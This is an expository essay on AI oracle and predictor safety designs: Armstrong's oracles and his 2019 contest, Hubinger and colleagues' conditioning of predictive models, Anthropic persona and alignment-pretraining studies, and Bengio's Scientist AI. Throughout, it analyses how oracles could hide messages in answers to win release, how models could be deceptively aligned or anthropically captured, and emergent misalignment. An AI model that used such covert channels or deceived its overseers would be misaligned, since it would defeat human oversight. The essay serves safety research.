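Alice can prevent it if she can check the first answer before asking for the second. Suppose there are ten doors with ten more behind each, and a sign behind the correct first door confirms she chose well. She goes through, gives the first oracle its full reward and ends its episode. That oracle gains nothing from a key completed later, so its best answer is the honest one. The second oracle has only ten possible answers and no half-finished key to complete. Armstrong concludes that the design suits questions people can split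 into small parts and verify one part at a time.

Verification removes the first oracle's motive, but its honest answer could still help the second oracle by chance. Suppose one of the 1,024 pairs of answers would persuade a reader to release the oracle, and the first oracle's honest answer is equally likely to be any of its 32. About 3% of the time, that answer will be the first half of the dangerous pair, and the second oracle can then choose the other half. This risk is far lower than if the two oracles searched all 1,024 pairs together, but it grows with every answer that people remember.

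### The 2019 contest

In July 2019, Armstrong's *Contest: $1,000 for good questions to ask to an Oracle AI* offered $350 for the best question for each of the two oracle designs, and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. People could enter as often as they liked until the end of August. After seeing some early entries, Armstrong required entrants to state how long an episode would last and how the oracle would get its score by the end of it. They could run the oracle only once per episode, and they had to justify using more than one oracle on the same problem.

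Armstrong split the low-bandwidth prize between two people (*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, 2020). One of them, Wei Dai, had proposed asking the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime that someone was committing or planning. The oracle would choose from a list that paired every location on Earth with places to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. Police would search the chosen place, investigate further if they found enough evidence, and reward the oracle according to how serious the crime was. Dai said this could support a "minimally intrusive police state".

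The other winner, who posted as William_S, applied the project-funding method to criticism. People list lines of thought about what might be wrong with a plan for building a safe AI. They spend a fixed time on the one the oracle picks and on another chosen at random, then reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful. Someone who submitted a similar entry conceded that this rewards apparent rather than actual insight. Armstrong replied that the problem would remain until someone could measure actual insight.

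Other entrants wanted the oracle to find the worst bug in a program, choose the prison company whose inmates would reoffend least, or pick the neighbourhoods to evacuate before a natural disaster. Armstrong rejected questions such as how best to make AI safe "in less than 100 words", because they did not include a list of answers.

The entries covered a wide range of subjects, which suggests that human judgement can score almost any multiple-choice question if people are willing to wait for the result. Many of the lists were not short, however. The sizes below are illustrative where the entrant gave no number:

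| Question | Possible answers | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which friend will surprise me most? (Armstrong's own example) | 8 friends | 3 |
| Which criticism of a plan deserves more thought? | 32 lines of thought | 5 |
| Which company's value will rise most? | 1,000 companies | 10 |
| Where is the evidence of the worst crime? | Every 10-metre square of land, with 10 places to look in each | 44 |
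| Which neighbourhoods should people evacuate? | Any combination of 100 neighbourhoods | 100 |
| Which ten of a million experiments are the most valuable? | Any set of ten | 178 |

To keep the judges unbiased, the entrant who proposed the last question suggested that a program pick three experiments at random and a panel rank the results before anyone saw the oracle's list. This addresses a weakness of the project-funding method, but it lets the oracle send far more information than the design was meant to allow.

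The number of bits isn't a complete measure of danger, since a map reference can't contain a persuasive argument. But nobody could review some 15 trillion search locations one by one. Dai's entry is safe only if searching a place that the oracle names is harmless wherever that place is, and his proposal doesn't establish this. (Bengio's Scientist AI puts no such limit on the number of answers and instead limits what the system aims for.)

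The largest of the smaller prizes, $150, went to a commenter called cousin_it for a flaw that mainly affects oracles with long answers. Dai's worry about a hostile AI sending messages to the present gets worse if one oracle predicts what people will write next month, when they will be reading another oracle's prediction for the month after. A message could then travel back along the chain from the distant future. A partial remedy that came out of the discussion is to stop using oracles for as long as the prediction period whenever an erasure happens. Limiting the oracle to a list of answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If one course of action on the list would stop a hostile AI and another would let it win, that AI could promise the oracle the highest reward for recommending the second, and the oracle would recommend it.

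### Scoring the list only after an erasure

One entry, which won no prize, combined the two designs. The oracle picks an answer o from the list, and people normally read it and don't score it. If an erasure hides the answer, they draw an answer l at random from the same list, act on it and calculate its reward R(l). The oracle receives R(l) if o = l and minus infinity otherwise.

As written, the formula fails. On any list with at least two answers the random draw might not match, so every answer has an expected reward of minus infinity and the oracle has no reason to prefer one to another. Replacing minus infinity with any finite constant c fixes this. With n answers on the list and an erasure probability p, the expected reward becomes

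p · [(1/n) · E(R(o)) + (1 − 1/n) · c]

where E(R(o)) is the average reward when people act on o. Only that term depends on the answer, so the oracle picks the one that would work best if people followed it.

The entrant admitted that a single oracle of this kind is no safer than an ordinary low-bandwidth one. If the answer o would lead to the oracle's escape, it would still do so when people drew it at random, and the oracle would collect the reward.

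The advantage comes from running many such oracles in sequence. In the entrant's example, people ask for advice on building a better processor, and each oracle adds one piece. If an erasure happens, the sequence stops, and people build a processor from the advice so far and measure its performance. Each oracle earns a reward only when no later oracle answers, so it gains nothing by leaving half a message for the next one. A small chance of verification is enough here, whereas in Alice's problem people had to verify every answer before asking for another. Twenty oracles with 32 possible answers each would supply 100 bits of advice, and with a 1% chance of erasure each time, people would receive the full set about 82% of the time.

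Training such an oracle would be slow because, with those numbers, only one question in 3,200 on average would have both an erasure and a random draw that matches the oracle's answer. People would also be following 20 pieces of advice that nobody had tested together, and advice that is sound at each step can still combine badly by accident.

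## Conditioning language models to predict safe human work

Armstrong and O'Rorke designed rewards for machines that nobody knew how to build. By 2023, companies were selling access to large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text in documents gathered mostly from the internet. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposed giving a much stronger model of this kind a description of a situation in which capable people would have done some difficult work, then letting it predict what they wrote. Its running example is AI safety research.

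### What a language model's camera records

The proposal draws on an example from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano and others. Engineers train a model to predict what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens, the footage can look the same as if the diamond were still there. The model may represent the theft internally, since predicting footage well requires some understanding of thieves and screens, but it outputs only footage. Christiano and his coauthors ask how to extract the model's other knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues assume this problem is unsolved and ask what people can safely do with the predicted footage.

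In their account, a language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training text. People write things down, websites publish them, and a company collects and filters the pages. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a model that predicts text well needs some representation of the world that produced it.

The model treats a prompt as an observation, infers the circumstances that probably produced it, and predicts what else the camera would record in those circumstances. The inference can run backwards in time. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, for example, it was probably there yesterday. The inference also depends on what other information the model has. Hubinger gives the example of a model told that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, it might infer that he went home to his family, but if its data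 shows that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer an earthquake.

Hubinger and colleagues call a condition of this kind an observation conditional. A user can tell the model that the camera shows a diamond, but has no way to tell it that the vault contains one. Everything the model learned from was a record, and people can fake records or get them wrong. Adding "this is true" to a prompt just adds another sentence that somebody might have written. So a user who wants

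P(text | the document solves the problem)

can get only

P(text | the document claims to solve the problem).

Adding more observations to the prompt narrows the gap, such as technical reviews, signed endorsements from researchers, or evidence that the document stayed online for days and didn't first appear on April 1st. None of these closes the gap completely, because someone could fake them too.

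The authors illustrate this with two prompts to a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model replied that no single solution exists and went on to generalities about defining goals. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction announcing that the report contained a full solution. The label had changed what sort of document the model was predicting. But the introduction didn't include the solution, and the authors acknowledge they can't tell whether it was the model's best attempt at one. This method also didn't seem to work on the purely pre-trained version, which makes it a weak example of conditioning a pure predictor.

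Asking a language model for a document from 2050 might produce better research if the model predicted what would actually be written in 2050. Informal tests in *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggest that an earlier version of GPT-3.5 didn't make this kind of prediction. It often judged newspaper articles to be fake when they carried dates after 2022, though it sometimes judged the same article to be real when the date was changed to 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The paper suggests training models on text tagged with its true date and web address, so that users can specify both.

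### When the likeliest author is another AI

The main danger in the proposal is that the model may predict text written by an AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. The same shift could happen with research papers. GPT-3.5 had already shown a mild form of the problem. When asked to continue an article about the future of AI, it produced several bland paragraphs and finished with "This article was written by an AI writer."

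Bayes' rule shows why asking for more impressive work makes this worse. Suppose only two kinds of author could have produced the document, a person or a malign AI. Then

P(AI wrote it | the document exists) = a / (a + h)

where a is the probability, before seeing the document, that a malign AI exists and writes it, and h is the probability that a person writes it. The following numbers are invented for illustration:

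| Chance that a person writes it | Chance that a malign AI writes it | AI's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 1 in ten million | 9% |
| 1 in ten million | 1 in ten million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in ten million | 99% |

The AI does not become more likely from one row to the next. The work becomes harder for people, but a superintelligent AI that wanted to deceive the reader could produce an easy document or a hard one. The model assigns some probability to such an AI already existing. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a user who conditions on anything less likely than that should expect the model to predict the AI's output.

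The model only has to give some weight to the possibility of such an AI, even if none exists and the training data contains no examples of one. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent either. The authors compare it to a human researcher who is doing their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should trust.

For planning purposes, they assume that reading such an output is always fatal. This seems too strong for a model with roughly human abilities, since its imitation of a superhuman manipulator can't be more cunning than the model itself. But a proposed safety method with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw could do great damage without any superhuman persuasion, and safety proposals are exactly what their users would be requesting.

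Predicting the future is fairly safe if malign AIs are unlikely to appear, but in that case people would probably have been safe anyway. If malign AIs are likely, the predictions are dangerous just when people most need help. To reduce the overall risk, users therefore need conditions under which a human author is more likely than in the real world.

### Ways to keep the author human

One option is to condition the model on events that would hold back AI development, such as the destruction of chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare, or a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. These events don't have to be desirable, because the predicted researchers only have to find an answer that people in the real world can use.

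The floor limits how far this can go, because a war rules out AIs that someone might have built later but not one that already exists. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a war and a 1 in 100 chance that the survivors solve the problem, for a combined probability of 1 in 100,000. If it also assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a malign AI that already exists and would fake the entire record, that AI accounts for 91% of the total probability of the two scenarios.

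Training a model only on older text would lower the minimum probability it assigns to a hidden superintelligence, because one was less likely to exist in the past, but it would also discard recent data. A user could instead ask a model trained on current text about an alternative past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020, but its training data contains plenty of evidence that no such war happened. The model might treat the prompt as fiction, or as a sign that someone had manipulated the record.

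Users could also divide a long project among many short predictions, each covering too little time for a dangerous AI to appear. They would have to run these in parallel, because pasting one answer into the next prompt would give the model evidence of an AI author. A year's research that appears overnight is less likely to be human than research that took a year. Checking each answer before asking the next doesn't solve this problem, since even a correct answer appears too quickly, although such checks could make a series of questions safer in Armstrong's low-bandwidth design.

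Running the model many times in parallel raises the chance that at least one run predicts a malign author. If each run has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance across 100 runs is 63%. The risk doesn't accumulate this way if the model's predictions already reflect a firm answer on whether malign AIs are likely and only its users are unsure, because then either all the runs are safe or all are dangerous.

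One of the other remedies is to condition on AI companies having adopted a safe method of building AI, but the user would need to name the method, and people don't know which one to name. Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns that the text it predicts is never written by an AI. They would need an almost perfect filter, and a malign AI could still get people to write its text for it. Another option is to accept only machine-checkable proofs, but few of the outputs people want can take that form.

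"Conditioning Predictive Models" considers it more promising to ask the model how best to condition it than to ask it about AI alignment as a whole. People are more likely to make progress on the narrower question, so a good answer to it is more likely to look like human work.

This approach stops working at the limit of what people could do, which Hubinger and colleagues put at what a group of highly capable people could achieve in perhaps five years under perfect conditions. A prompt that asks for something beyond any conceivable human society practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI's output. Below the limit, they recommend trying steadily less likely conditions and stopping when the output no longer improves, because going further adds risk without benefit. By that standard, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" is a bad prompt until a model can produce one. They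 hope to use the work models produce below the limit to align models that exceed it, and they say the method can't scale indefinitely.

They also worry about predictions that bring about their own truth, for which they consider a random-number device much like the counterfactual oracle's erasures.

### Anthropic capture

Hubinger and colleagues use "anthropic capture" for a case in which a model treats its training data as the product of a simulation. The term comes from anthropic reasoning in philosophy, which concerns what observers can infer from the fact that they exist and see what they see, and is unrelated to the AI company Anthropic. A future AI might run a huge number of simulations in which a copy of the model receives the same text as the real model up to some point, and then text the AI chooses. If the real model assigned enough probability to being in one of these simulations,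 the AI could change the model's predictions by choosing what happens in them. Wei Dai had earlier raised a similar worry about the counterfactual oracle.

A model might start out assigning a high probability to simulations, or an unlikely prompt might raise that probability. Conditioning can't fix the problem, because a simulation can contain anything a user might put in a prompt. Moving the prediction into the past lowers the chance of a hidden superintelligence, but it doesn't help with simulations either.

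Whether simulations affect the trained model's predictions depends on how the model represents its camera. It might represent the camera as a particular physical process, such as the collection of pages from certain websites between 2015 and 2022, in which case what a simulated camera records would be irrelevant. Alternatively, it might take into account every process that could have generated its data, including simulations. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction, does this by considering all computable explanations and giving more weight to simpler ones.

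Training gives a model no obvious reason to spend capacity on simulations, so the problem may never arise. But the authors worry that a sufficiently general search for explanations would include simulations as a side effect. They expect ruling this out would take interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings. This worry is much more speculative than the one about AI authors, for which GPT-3.5 had already provided a harmless example.

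### Why prediction looked like the easiest goal to train

Everything so far assumes that training produces a predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* identifies deceptive alignment as the main threat to this assumption. A deceptively aligned model has some other goal and predicts well during training only so that training won't change it. The paper argues that this is less likely for a predictor than for other advanced systems, because prediction is a simple goal.

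They compare how much information it takes to specify each goal for a system that already has a good model of the world. "Satisfy human preferences" takes a lot, since the system needs a way to find those preferences among all the facts it knows. "Predict the next token" (a token is a word or part of one) takes very little. Almost all the difficulty of prediction is in modelling the world, which a deceptive system would have to do too.

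Suppose training favours the goal with the shorter description, by a factor of two for each bit of difference. A deceptive goal 20 bits shorter than "satisfy human preferences" would have an advantage of about a million to one. If it were only two bits shorter than "predict the next token", its advantage would be four to one, which other features of training might outweigh. Nobody can measure these lengths in a real network, so the argument can be used to compare goals but not to estimate the probability of deception.

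An honest predictor has to specify a camera, meaning the process that collects its data, and this creates two problems. The simplest predictor may be one that considers every possible source of its data, which makes it vulnerable to anthropic capture. A deceptive model can also avoid specifying a camera in advance, because it can work out during use which interpretation serves its purpose. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers make the real data-collection process as simple as possible, so that an honest predictor has less to specify.

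Two other features of pre-training seem to help. It rewards each prediction separately, so it gives no direct reward for planning ahead, and a model can do well for a long time without understanding its own situation. But predicting people requires the ability to model long-term plans, and later training could turn that ability to other uses. Deception is also harder to catch than with a counterfactual oracle, whose prediction can be checked against a real outcome whenever an erasure happens. Nobody can check a prediction about research after a war that never took place.

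The further training that turns a predictor into a product is a more immediate problem for the argument. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that the resulting model still predicts text, but under some extra condition. The alternative is that training has produced an agent that pursues high ratings.

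They find some support in a mathematical result by Korbak and colleagues. Developers often penalize the model for moving too far from its pre-trained probabilities. If p₀(x) is the pre-trained probability of an answer x, r(x) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best achievable policy is

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

This has the form of a Bayesian update, with the pre-trained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If two possible answers have prior probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the less likely one gets a reward that is higher by 2, its probability rises to 45% with β = 1 and to 86% with β = 0.5.

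The formula, like the proof for the counterfactual oracle, does not establish what objective a trained network has. Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not know which condition they have imposed, because a model conditioned on "this is a very helpful AI" could get the same ratings as one conditioned on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful".

### AI assistants and text about AI

Since 2023, developers have gone against the paper's central advice to predict people and never AIs. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, write that one of the first things a language model learns after pre-training is that the character it voices, called the Assistant, is an AI. They think the Assistant therefore draws on whatever the training text contains about AIs, including HAL 9000 and the Terminator.

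In one example, the researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example in stories and essays about AI takeover. Since the opening words presupposed a secret goal, the result is no evidence that Claude had one. But nothing in its later training plausibly rewarded an interest in paperclips, which suggests that the model completed the sentence with what an AI in a story would say.

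In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI can make models misaligned. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters each on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. One model received the ordinary text, and another received text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two received the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

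The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. They drew some scenarios from articles and podcasts, and wrote the synthetic documents to match these. They took the rest from textbooks and wrote no matching documents. The figures show how often each model chose the misaligned option before any further training:

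| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. A model choosing at random between the two options would score 50%, so the model trained on extra bad examples behaved about as if it had no preference. The extra bad examples also had no effect on the textbook scenarios. The good examples had a large effect on both sets, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. Filtering also helped, which suggests that ordinary discussion of AI pushes models somewhat towards the misaligned option.

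Tice and colleagues next trained all four models on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model with ordinary training text chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The model with extra bad examples was also less misaligned than the ordinary one after this training. In a separate comparison, adding good examples only during the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as including them throughout, with misalignment rates of 15.2% and 13.2% after further training.

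The models were small and chose between two written options, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition. They didn't use the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that is now common at leading companies. Even so, the results fit the predictor view, since each model answered roughly as the AIs in its training text would have. The results also point to a different remedy from the 2023 paper's. Other language models wrote nearly 15 million synthetic documents for the study, whereas Hubinger's team had considered removing AI-written text.

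### Whether trained assistants still behave as predictors

Marks and colleagues argue that training after the predictive stage mostly refines one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. Some of their best evidence comes from emergent misalignment. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code.

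A conditioned predictor should infer different sorts of author from nearly the same insecure code, depending on whether someone asked for the flaw. Someone who slips a security flaw into a program unasked is probably malicious or careless, while someone who writes one on request is only following instructions. Tice et al. found that adding good examples to pre-training didn't prevent emergent misalignment, so a favourable starting point doesn't protect a model from later evidence that the author is malicious or careless.

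Research on model internals gives more limited support. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can detect emotion from internal activity as accurately in models that have only been pre-trained as in versions trained to follow instructions. The later training rearranged these representations but didn't create them, as one would expect if it selects from existing material. However, a model could keep its old representations of emotion and still acquire new goals.

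Later training also changes how strongly a prompt steers a model. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) finds that the average effect of personas after further training ranges from 0.76 to 4.96 times its original size. In the open model OLMo-3, training on example answers strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of personal attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three tasks. A prompt that reliably specifies a human author before such training may therefore do so less reliably afterwards.

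A coin-flip experiment is harder to explain as pure prediction. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and ask a question about dice if it lands heads, or request a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The model tends to prefer the dice task. The message stops just before the user reports the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The researchers repeated the test with 50 combinations of tasks, switching which side of the coin went with the preferred task, and the bias toward that task persisted. The purely pre-trained version of the model typically gave each result a probability of around 50%.

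Claude was predicting the user's words, so an accurate model of the Assistant's character shouldn't have affected the coin. A defender of the predictor view could reply that later training had taught the model to expect transcripts without harmful requests. That is possible, but a defender could redescribe almost any change in behaviour as a new condition in the same way. Marks and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't quite support treating further training as only conditioning.

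Researchers have also found that assistants behave much like pre-trained models on most text outside a conversation. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a programming file and completed the file. This is evidence against the idea that the whole network pursues a hidden goal in every setting, though a few exceptions remain, such as the coin flips.

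The answer may change as companies do more reinforcement learning. Networks without pre-training have learned superhuman chess through reinforcement learning, so it can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch. It is less clear whether it does so in language models. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training data, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

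They say that the predictor view didn't seem to become less useful during 2025, when this training grew substantially. This is the impression of people who work with the models every day, and no controlled comparison supports it. Anthropic says it is less confident that the view is complete, or that it will hold as training becomes longer and more intensive. This matters for the 2023 proposal because Hubinger and colleagues accept that none of their safeguards would apply to a model that training had turned into something other than a predictor.

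## Bengio's Scientist AI as designed in 2025

Conditioning a language model only lets a user ask what text would exist under certain circumstances. In February 2025, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and twelve co-authors described Scientist AI, a system meant to answer questions about the circumstances themselves. Their paper contains no equations and is a research plan for a system that nobody had yet built.

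### From observations to a probability

The design has two parts. The world model takes observations and generates theories about what caused them, each with a probability. The inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X, based on all the theories.

Bengio and colleagues use the example of wet grass. It's easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it rained, but harder to say how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet. To see how the two parts would handle the harder question, suppose the observations are records of one garden and the world model has found two theories. In both, rain falls on 20% of nights (the numbers here are invented) and always wets the grass. In theory A, nothing else wets it. In theory B, a sprinkler also wets it on half of the dry nights.

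The world model weights each theory by its prior probability times the probability of the observations under that theory. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. If the sprinkler takes 3 bits to describe, theory B starts with an eighth of A's weight. If the garden records are eight times as probable under B, the two theories end up with equal weight.

A user now asks whether it rained last night, given that the grass is wet this morning:

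| | Theory A: rain only | Theory B: rain and a sprinkler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight before the question | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of wet grass on any morning | 20% | 60% |
| Weight given that the grass is wet | 25% | 75% |
| Chance that it rained, given wet grass | 100% | 33% |

The inference machine should return 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33%, or 50%. A system that had kept only theory A would have returned 100%. Bengio and his coauthors consider this overconfidence a safety problem, because a system can do well in ordinary training with any single explanation that fits the data. If two explanations fit equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, the system may have kept only the one that doesn't.

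Real questions involve far more than two theories, and each theory leaves many things unstated, such as snow, sleet and who turned the sprinkler on. There are too many combinations to add up, so the inference machine is a neural network that learns to approximate the total. The world model can generate training examples for it by picking a theory according to its weight and simulating what would happen. The paper compares this to the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although strong play takes a large network. A network can practise on as many simulated games as computing power allows. Similarly, the authors expect to need real data mainly to identify the right theories, after which more computing power should be enough to improve the answers.

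To produce the theories, they propose generative flow networks, which learn to generate each candidate with probability proportional to its score. These networks should produce A and B about equally often, whereas a search for the single best theory would discard one of them. The authors acknowledge that researchers had so far used these methods only for short theories about narrow subjects, with networks much smaller than the leading language models.

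### Three pillars of agency

The paper names three pillars of agency: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. It claims that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers it describes, so removing any one would prevent most of those dangers. Scientist AI keeps intelligence but restricts both affordances and goal-directedness, for redundancy.

The Scientist AI design restricts the system's affordances to returning probabilities. This is a real limit, but people will act on the answers, as they would with any oracle.

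A goal-directed system, in the paper's definition, prefers one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes them. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer has no such preference, because the logarithm is a proper scoring rule. If the designers count one class double, the classifier does have a preference. Suppose the true chance of that class is p and the classifier reports q. It then maximizes

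2p · log q + (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

and the best report is q = 2p/(1 + p). A true chance of 20% becomes a report of 33%.

This is a much weaker kind of preference than wanting to escape from a box, because the skewed classifier isn't trying to bring anything about. But under this definition, the designers need to keep out of training any reason to favour an answer other than its accuracy. A language model that has only learned to predict text meets this requirement. According to the authors, it acquires goals when developers train it to follow instructions or earn human approval, or when a user builds it into a loop that pursues a goal.

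*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical post on an AI safety forum, praises the three categories but says that enough intelligence can trivially lead to the other two. This seems plausible for affordances, since a clever system could do more with a narrow channel. It's less clear why understanding the world better would by itself make a system prefer one outcome to another. The more serious possibility is that training produces a preference by accident.

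### Separating "someone wrote X" from "X is true"

If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the training data, that establishes only that someone wrote it. Bengio and his co-authors therefore treat the truth of the sentence as a latent variable, meaning something not directly observed that the system has to infer. The truth of a claim is one possible cause of someone writing it, and the writer's motives are another.

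Suppose a new drug has a 30% chance of working. Its manufacturer has a 95% chance of announcing that the drug works if it does and an 80% chance if it doesn't, so the announcement raises the probability that it works only to 34%. An independent laboratory has a 90% chance of reporting that the drug works if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so the same claim from the laboratory raises the probability to 79%. A text predictor continuing the manufacturer's web page would rightly predict praise for the drug whether or not it works.

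This is how the design addresses the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Hubinger's team had tried to work around. In the example of the guarded diamond, a user of Scientist AI could ask how likely it is that the diamond is in the vault, given the footage. An undisturbed diamond would explain the footage, but so would a thief who put a screen in front of the camera, and the answer depends on how much weight each theory has. In the notes to a podcast interview recorded in April 2026, Wiblin summarizes Bengio's aim as letting people ask in ordinary language what the model believes.

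The query might not mean what the user thinks it means. The variable labelled "the diamond is in the vault" might track the diamond, or it might track whether a careful person watching the footage would conclude that the diamond is there. The two agree in every case that people have been able to check, so those cases can't show which one the variable tracks. Bengio and his colleagues hope that a preference for short theories will keep claims and facts separate, and a diamond seems simpler to describe than a human judgement about one. However, a system that already has a detailed model of human readers could refer to their judgements without making its theory much longer. Unlike a text predictor, the design gives people a way to ask about the diamond itself, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will interpret the question literally.

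*The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's team at LawZero, describes a later version of the design and gives more detail on how the system would learn the difference. Contextualization puts the direct measurements, outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results in the training data into a special factual syntax. It turns everything else into a record of who communicated what, when and where. Some statements in the training data are therefore marked as true, and the system can put its own hypotheses in the same syntax.

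Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, and each copy would make this harder to correct. With contextualized data, the system would instead learn more from each copy about the people who make the claim. This works only if the data is sorted reliably, because the system would treat a forged measurement written in the factual syntax as an established fact.

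### Safeguards against a hidden agent

Bengio and his co-authors accept that agency could still emerge in unexpected ways, and they propose several safeguards.

Bengio and his coauthors start with a training objective that stays fixed whatever happens in the world. In reinforcement learning, a system's reward depends on the consequences of its actions. Scientist AI would learn from a static dataset and a prior chosen in advance, so training could improve its score only by changing its own parameters. People's reactions to its answers would not affect the score, which is also what an erasure achieves for the counterfactual oracle. Bengio and his coauthors admit that some danger returns if users ask for plans of action, because choosing the plans most likely to succeed resembles maximizing a reward.

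Another safeguard is that every question should have only one correct answer, because a hidden agent could exploit any freedom to choose among several. The definition of conditional probability leaves one such gap. It is

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

and if X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero. Suppose training checks the system's answer q by testing whether q · P(X) equals P(X and Y). When both probabilities are zero, every q passes. Bengio and his co-authors compare this to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. They would have the system reject impossible premises, and also premises whose probability falls below some small limit. The second precaution matters because in the same test, with a premise that has a one-in-a-billion chance, even an answer that is wrong by 50 percentage points produces an error of only 0.0000000005. They also suggest asking about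 a world that the AI's answers can't affect, provided that the supposition doesn't contradict the data.

The system would also keep no memory between questions. Each query would go to a fresh copy, and the same query would always get the same result. An agent needs a lasting record of its goals and situation, and the lack of memory removes the obvious place to store one. But the network's parameters persist between queries, and a goal could be stored there. Bengio and his coauthors recognize that a hidden agent might work out its situation from clues in the question, and they recommend that questions not refer to the AI itself.

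Finally, the prior should favour honest theories over those that explain the data but also contain a hidden agenda. Adding an agenda makes a theory longer, and an extra 10 bits would divide its prior probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. An agenda that made the theory's predictions worse would reduce its weight further. The inference machine would also have little computing power to spare, so using any of it for plotting would make its other answers less accurate.

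The arithmetic is correct, but it supports the conclusion less firmly than it seems to. It assumes that a theory with an agenda is an honest theory with the agenda added. In the scenario that Hubinger's team called anthropic capture, an AI in a simulation produces the data. That would be a rival explanation with its own length, and nobody knows whether it would be longer than the honest theory. There could also be many theories with agendas. About a thousand of them, each 10 bits longer than the honest theory, would together have about as much prior weight as it does, although their agendas would tend to cancel out unless they agreed.

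The prior applies to the theories that the world model proposes, but the inference machine is a neural network. It could assign sensible weights to honest theories and still have acquired a goal of its own in training. The 2025 paper cites the fixed objective and the shortage of computing power as safeguards against this, but says that more research is needed. The formal argument of 2026 addresses this case.

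### One correct answer instead of a short list

Like Armstrong's low-bandwidth oracle, Scientist AI seems to have a very narrow channel, since it only returns numbers. Counting the possible outputs shows how narrow it is:

| Output | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| A guardrail's decision to allow or block one action | 1 |
| One probability, to three decimal places | about 10 |
| A hundred such probabilities | about 1,000 |
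| A 500-word explanation, with 1,000 choices for each word | about 5,000 |

Only the first of these would satisfy the 5-bit limit in Armstrong's examples, and a guardrail that checks a million actions passes a million bits. The design is also meant to let users demand explanations in as much detail as they like, so it isn't a low-bandwidth oracle by Armstrong's standard.

Scientist AI's safety depends on each question having one correct answer, rather than on limiting the number of possible answers. A program that prints a million digits of pi can't use them to send a message, because it has no control over what the digits are. If the question and the data fully determine each probability, Scientist AI can't send a message through its answers either, however many questions people ask.

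"Correct" here means correct according to the world model. The prior depends on the language in which the system writes its theories, so a different language would give different answers. The authors leave open how to choose it. The argument still holds because the designers settle the language before anyone asks a question, and the system can't change it to suit its purposes. Ambiguous questions are more of a problem, because a system that could choose how to interpret a question could sometimes choose the answer. For example, "Did it rain?" might or might not include a few drops at midnight.

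Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that no real network will reach the exact answer, which is a bigger difficulty. Suppose a network's answers are always within 0.02 of the correct probability. If the correct figure is 0.500, the network can return any of 41 values to three decimal places, from 0.480 to 0.520, or about 5.4 bits. That is slightly more than the 32 reviewed answers Armstrong allowed, and nobody has reviewed these 41. Over a hundred questions, the leeway adds up to more than 500 bits. Reducing the error to 0.001 would still leave three possible values, or about 1.6 bits, for each question.

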